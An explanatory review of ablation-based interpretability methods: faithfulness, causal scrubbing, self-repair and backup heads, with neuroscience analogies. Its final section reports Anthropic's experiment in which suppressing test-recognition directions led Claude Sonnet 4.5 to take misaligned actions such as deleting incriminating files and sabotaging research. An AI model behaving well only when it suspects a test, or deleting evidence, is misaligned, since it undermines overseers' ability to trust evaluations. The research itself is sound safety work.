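Here m(C) is performance with everything outside the circuit C ablated, m(M) is the full model's performance, and m(∅) is performance with every component ablated. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gets 90% right, the circuit gets 80%, and the fully ablated model gets 50% by guessing. The faithfulness is then (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75, whereas the plain ratio 80/90 would be about 0.89.

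A perfect circuit scores 1. The circuit should also be necessary, so Arora and colleagues ablate it and apply the same formula to the performance of the rest of the model. In this second test, a perfect circuit scores 0. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons came close to both scores.

High faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel, a circuit containing only one of them still passes the test. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit that left out two groups of heads, one of which works against the correct answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a closer match than the 26-head circuit achieved. To test completeness, they therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and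 model did behave alike for most sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets where the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

The score also depends on details of the ablation. When Miller and colleagues retested the 26-head circuit, its faithfulness was systematically lower if they replaced the other heads' outputs with their outputs on single three-name sentences instead of an average over many. Cutting individual connections between units matched the original hypothesis more closely than replacing whole outputs, and it raised the median score well above 100%. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, so a circuit can match the model on average and still be wrong about many of the sentences. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those sentences.

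Li and Janson suspected that spoofing by the ablated parts makes good circuits look bad. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, automatic search found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand and had 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, which suggests that the hand-built circuit was better than the other rules implied. Another possible explanation is that the optimal constants help perform the task, since the search fits a whole vector for every ablated component. Optimal ablation may therefore be a rather generous test of a whole circuit.

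### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which components matter but not what they compute. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed a stricter test of both. The group argued that researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that its output carries no useful information about the current input, not that the model would work without it. Resampling the output tests the first claim directly, because it keeps the component's usual range of outputs and breaks only their connection to the input.

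Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher hypothesizes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C is irrelevant. If so, replacing A's output on the input (5, 6, 7) with its output on (8, 0, 4) should be harmless, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Replacing C's output with its output on any other input should also be harmless. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the network's output and makes random swaps of every kind the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same.

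Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels, partial accounts of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84%, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. The group also tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, these heads raise the probability of "Potter". The simple version of this account recovered only 35%, but a version with more pathways, including matches on three consecutive tokens instead of one, recovered 86%.

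A false hypothesis can still pass the test. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later commented that few researchers had adopted it, partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations were bad. The results helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research a few months later.

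### A weaker test for sparser networks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. To make the networks easier to explain, they forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set loss.

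The team froze everything outside the circuit at its mean over the whole training set. This removes more information than using the mean over the task's examples, because it also deletes information that is constant within the task. The circuits were still about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

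Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires any two values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, and this held for only some tasks. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, as well as in whether they are active. One node has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Causal scrubbing also requires the circuit to keep working when an irrelevant node takes any value it had in training. In early experiments, this requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The 10-or-12 example suggests one reason. Resampling that component raises the loss twice as much as fixing it at its mean, and the pruned circuit would have to tolerate such noise from a very large number of nodes at once.

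They defend mean ablation by arguing that its errors should mostly make a circuit look worse. Unusual values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and then they should hurt performance much more often than they help. Freezing nodes could also hide variation that the model relies on, so they checked that ablating the circuit destroys performance. They found that circuits pass more easily with counterfactual replacements, but considered that test less satisfactory. In one task, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both versions of each example use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them doesn't disrupt the machinery that copies the name, so a circuit can omit it and still score well.

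This defense is reasonable for a circuit that someone proposed in advance, but weaker for one found by search, because an algorithm that looks for the lowest loss will favor circuits in which the frozen values happen to help. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

They do have evidence that does not depend on the replacement rule. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

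## Does the damage show what the part was doing?

A small ablation effect may mean that a part does little, or that other parts can do its job. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, three attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues switched off all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had found the reason in 2022. Eight other heads, which contribute little in the intact model, start copying the name once the name movers stop.

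### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, which is easy to calculate because the final vector is a sum. The total effect is how far ablating the layer lowers that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it ought to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it.

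To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of the rest. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model's training did not use dropout, so the model had never had to work with missing parts.

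Those experiments removed whole layers on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text from the training data. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. On some tokens the self-repair was larger than the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

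Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the ablated head supplied 0.5, and rescaling makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also depends on the replacement rule. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, resampling shortened the vector 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% and zero ablation 100%.

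### Finding the backups

The interaction formula can reveal a backup if someone removes the backup together with the part it replaces. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing pairs could still miss a job that three heads share and eight others back up.

Gong and colleagues start from a primary set S, the heads that researchers already believe do the job. For every other head u, they compute

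score(u) = size of u's ablation effect with S removed − size of u's ablation effect with S present

Size here means the variance of the resulting changes in the logits, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it, so nobody has to specify the right answer. Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does:

| Type of head | Effect with S present | Effect with S removed | Score |
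| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed either way | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head and an irrelevant head can be impossible to tell apart using any one-head measurement on the intact model, whether of activations, gradients or ablation effects. They also show that the change in a head's effect when S is ablated equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S, including three-way and higher ones, so one comparison gives this sum without a very large factorial design.

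With the three name movers as S, the method ranked the other 141 heads. The chance that a random backup ranked above a random non-backup was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken on the intact model and 0.5 for guessing. Some non-backups still ranked near the top, so average precision, which is 1 when all eight backups come first, was 0.557.

The researchers tested whether removing any important heads would bring out the same candidates. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. Using these sets in place of the name movers lowered the ranking score to 0.40, no better than guessing. The researchers also removed the name movers while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so those heads could not respond. The logit difference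 fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

The method's main limitation is that an analyst has to supply the primary set. It can find the backups for a known mechanism but not a mechanism that nobody has noticed, and self-repair makes mechanisms easy to overlook. Measuring direct effects, as McGrath and colleagues did, is one way to find candidates. The evidence for the method is also weaker outside the name-mover circuit. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

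*Methods matter*, a primer on brain-interference techniques, describes a similar problem that neuroscientists encountered with eye movements in primates. Two areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one of them has only temporary difficulties, but an animal that loses both has lasting ones.

### Damage from any disturbance

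Large effects can also mislead, because switching off a part disturbs the network at a point where it may be fragile regardless of what the part was computing. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

Mean-ablating a block with output x and average output x̄ amounts to adding the vector Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0), the shuffled version might be (0, 3, −1). It enters at the same place and has the same length, √10, but it no longer matches what the block computed. Then

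content effect = accuracy with the shuffled vector − accuracy with the real ablation

A content effect of zero means that an arbitrary push of the same size did just as much damage.

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Kousar and Zia tested it on 50,000 photographs. In the smallest version, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount. The average content effect over the 12 blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The same test did detect content effects in two classifiers that use only attention, of up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T.

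The near-zero average is less striking because ablating MambaVision's blocks does little damage, which limits how large a content effect can be. The average damage is 2.1 points in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Swin-T's average content effect is only 0.07 points, though eight of its 12 blocks have clear effects. When Kousar and Zia divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, they got 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so MambaVision is not unusual by this measure.

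Shuffling can also be harsher than the ablation it is meant to match, because it may put large values in channels that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled vectors caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision, flipping signs at random but keeping every number in its place, and got the same result. A single shuffle is also not enough, since the content effect for one Swin-T block was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 when averaged over ten.

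The blocks' content mattered far more when the researchers removed whole groups. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, or 3.7 times the sum. Across three model sizes, the ratios ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Shuffled vectors produced ratios of only 1.4 to 2.5, even when the blocks in a stage shared one shuffle so that their vectors stayed aligned. The remaining blocks therefore seem to compensate when one is removed, as with the name movers, so the small single-block effects don't show that the blocks do nothing useful. It is harder to tell whether attention matters more than Mamba, because MambaVision's attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks in the same stage.

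### Temporary silencing and permanent lesions

Damage can come from the disturbance itself, as an experiment on rats shows. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. Yet when the team briefly silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, performance dropped sharply. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and when it returned to the task ten days later, it performed as well as before the lesion.

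The same thing happened in zebra finches. Silencing a brain area called Nif reduced the song of adult birds to something like the babbling of young ones. But when the team destroyed Nif, the birds sang much as before once they resumed singing two days later. Neither the rats nor the birds had practiced in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery.

Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. Both returned to normal over the next few days. A simulation suggested that HVC neurons could have recovered by adjusting their sensitivity to the weaker input. HVC seems to have needed a certain level of input from Nif, but no instructions for the song.

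A switch-off ablation resembles the drug more than the lesion, because the later units get no time to adjust. Mean and optimal ablation reduce this problem by keeping the later units' input near its usual level. Training the network further after the removal would give it time to recover, but it could also relearn the function somewhere else, a possibility Otchy and colleagues took care to rule out in their experiments.

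### Parts that every task needs

A part whose content clearly matters to a task may not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined circuits for six tasks in five open-weight models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice test about copying colors, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automated method scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples.

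Removing that many components would probably hurt any task. The researchers therefore compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in the number of attention heads and MLP blocks. They calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the model scores 80% intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity on every task except Boolean logic.

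A random set is a weak comparison, though, because a component that every task needs will pass this test on all of them. The researchers also calculated a specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. Each cell below gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

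| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |

When circuits were made up of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task nearly as much as ablating its own. The circuits consisted largely of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

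The neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred across examples, so they don't give a general explanation of how the model does the task. For indirect object identification, ablating the neuron-level circuit did not change accuracy.

The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 on average.

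### The Donkey Kong transistor

A component that affects only one of the tested tasks may not be specific to that task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

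Engineers understand this chip completely, and none of its transistors is specialized for a game, though someone who knew nothing about the chip might call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits, and a game may or may not need any given one. Jonas and Kording thought the results were unlikely to generalize to other games.

A double dissociation would not solve this. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two games depend on partly different hardware, but neither transistor's function is to run a game. The same caution applies to a neuron-level circuit with a specificity gap of 29 points. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic, at every step. Researchers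 can approximate this more easily with a language model than with a brain, because they can write prompts that differ in only one respect.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

AI developers use a related experiment to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, never took a misaligned action in 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files while logging was off. But in more than 80% of them, it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

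For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent tests or fiction. They calculated four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario." The other ten, including one labeled "Fake or suspicious content", came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Taking one direction at a time, they then pushed the activations the opposite way at every token and reran the scenarios.

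| Test | Mentioned being tested, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. Suppressing these reduced the mentions by less and caused no misaligned actions, so a large change in an arbitrary direction is not enough to make the model misbehave.

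The control does not match the four prompt-pair directions, whose lengths varied. Random features may also have little to do with these scenarios. A stricter control would suppress features that are just as active in them but unrelated to testing. A direction might also combine recognizing tests with ethical restraint, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behavior, but it cannot rule this out.

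Pushing activations the opposite way also does more than remove information. It could insert the false information that a scenario is real, which Li and Janson call spoofing, or impair the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the altered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves in such scenarios. The normal model had refused without mentioning a test, which hints that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal.

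Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognizes tests. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because even with the most effective directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression and in some cases behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

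Anthropic included the same type of experiment in its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behavior had so far been modest.
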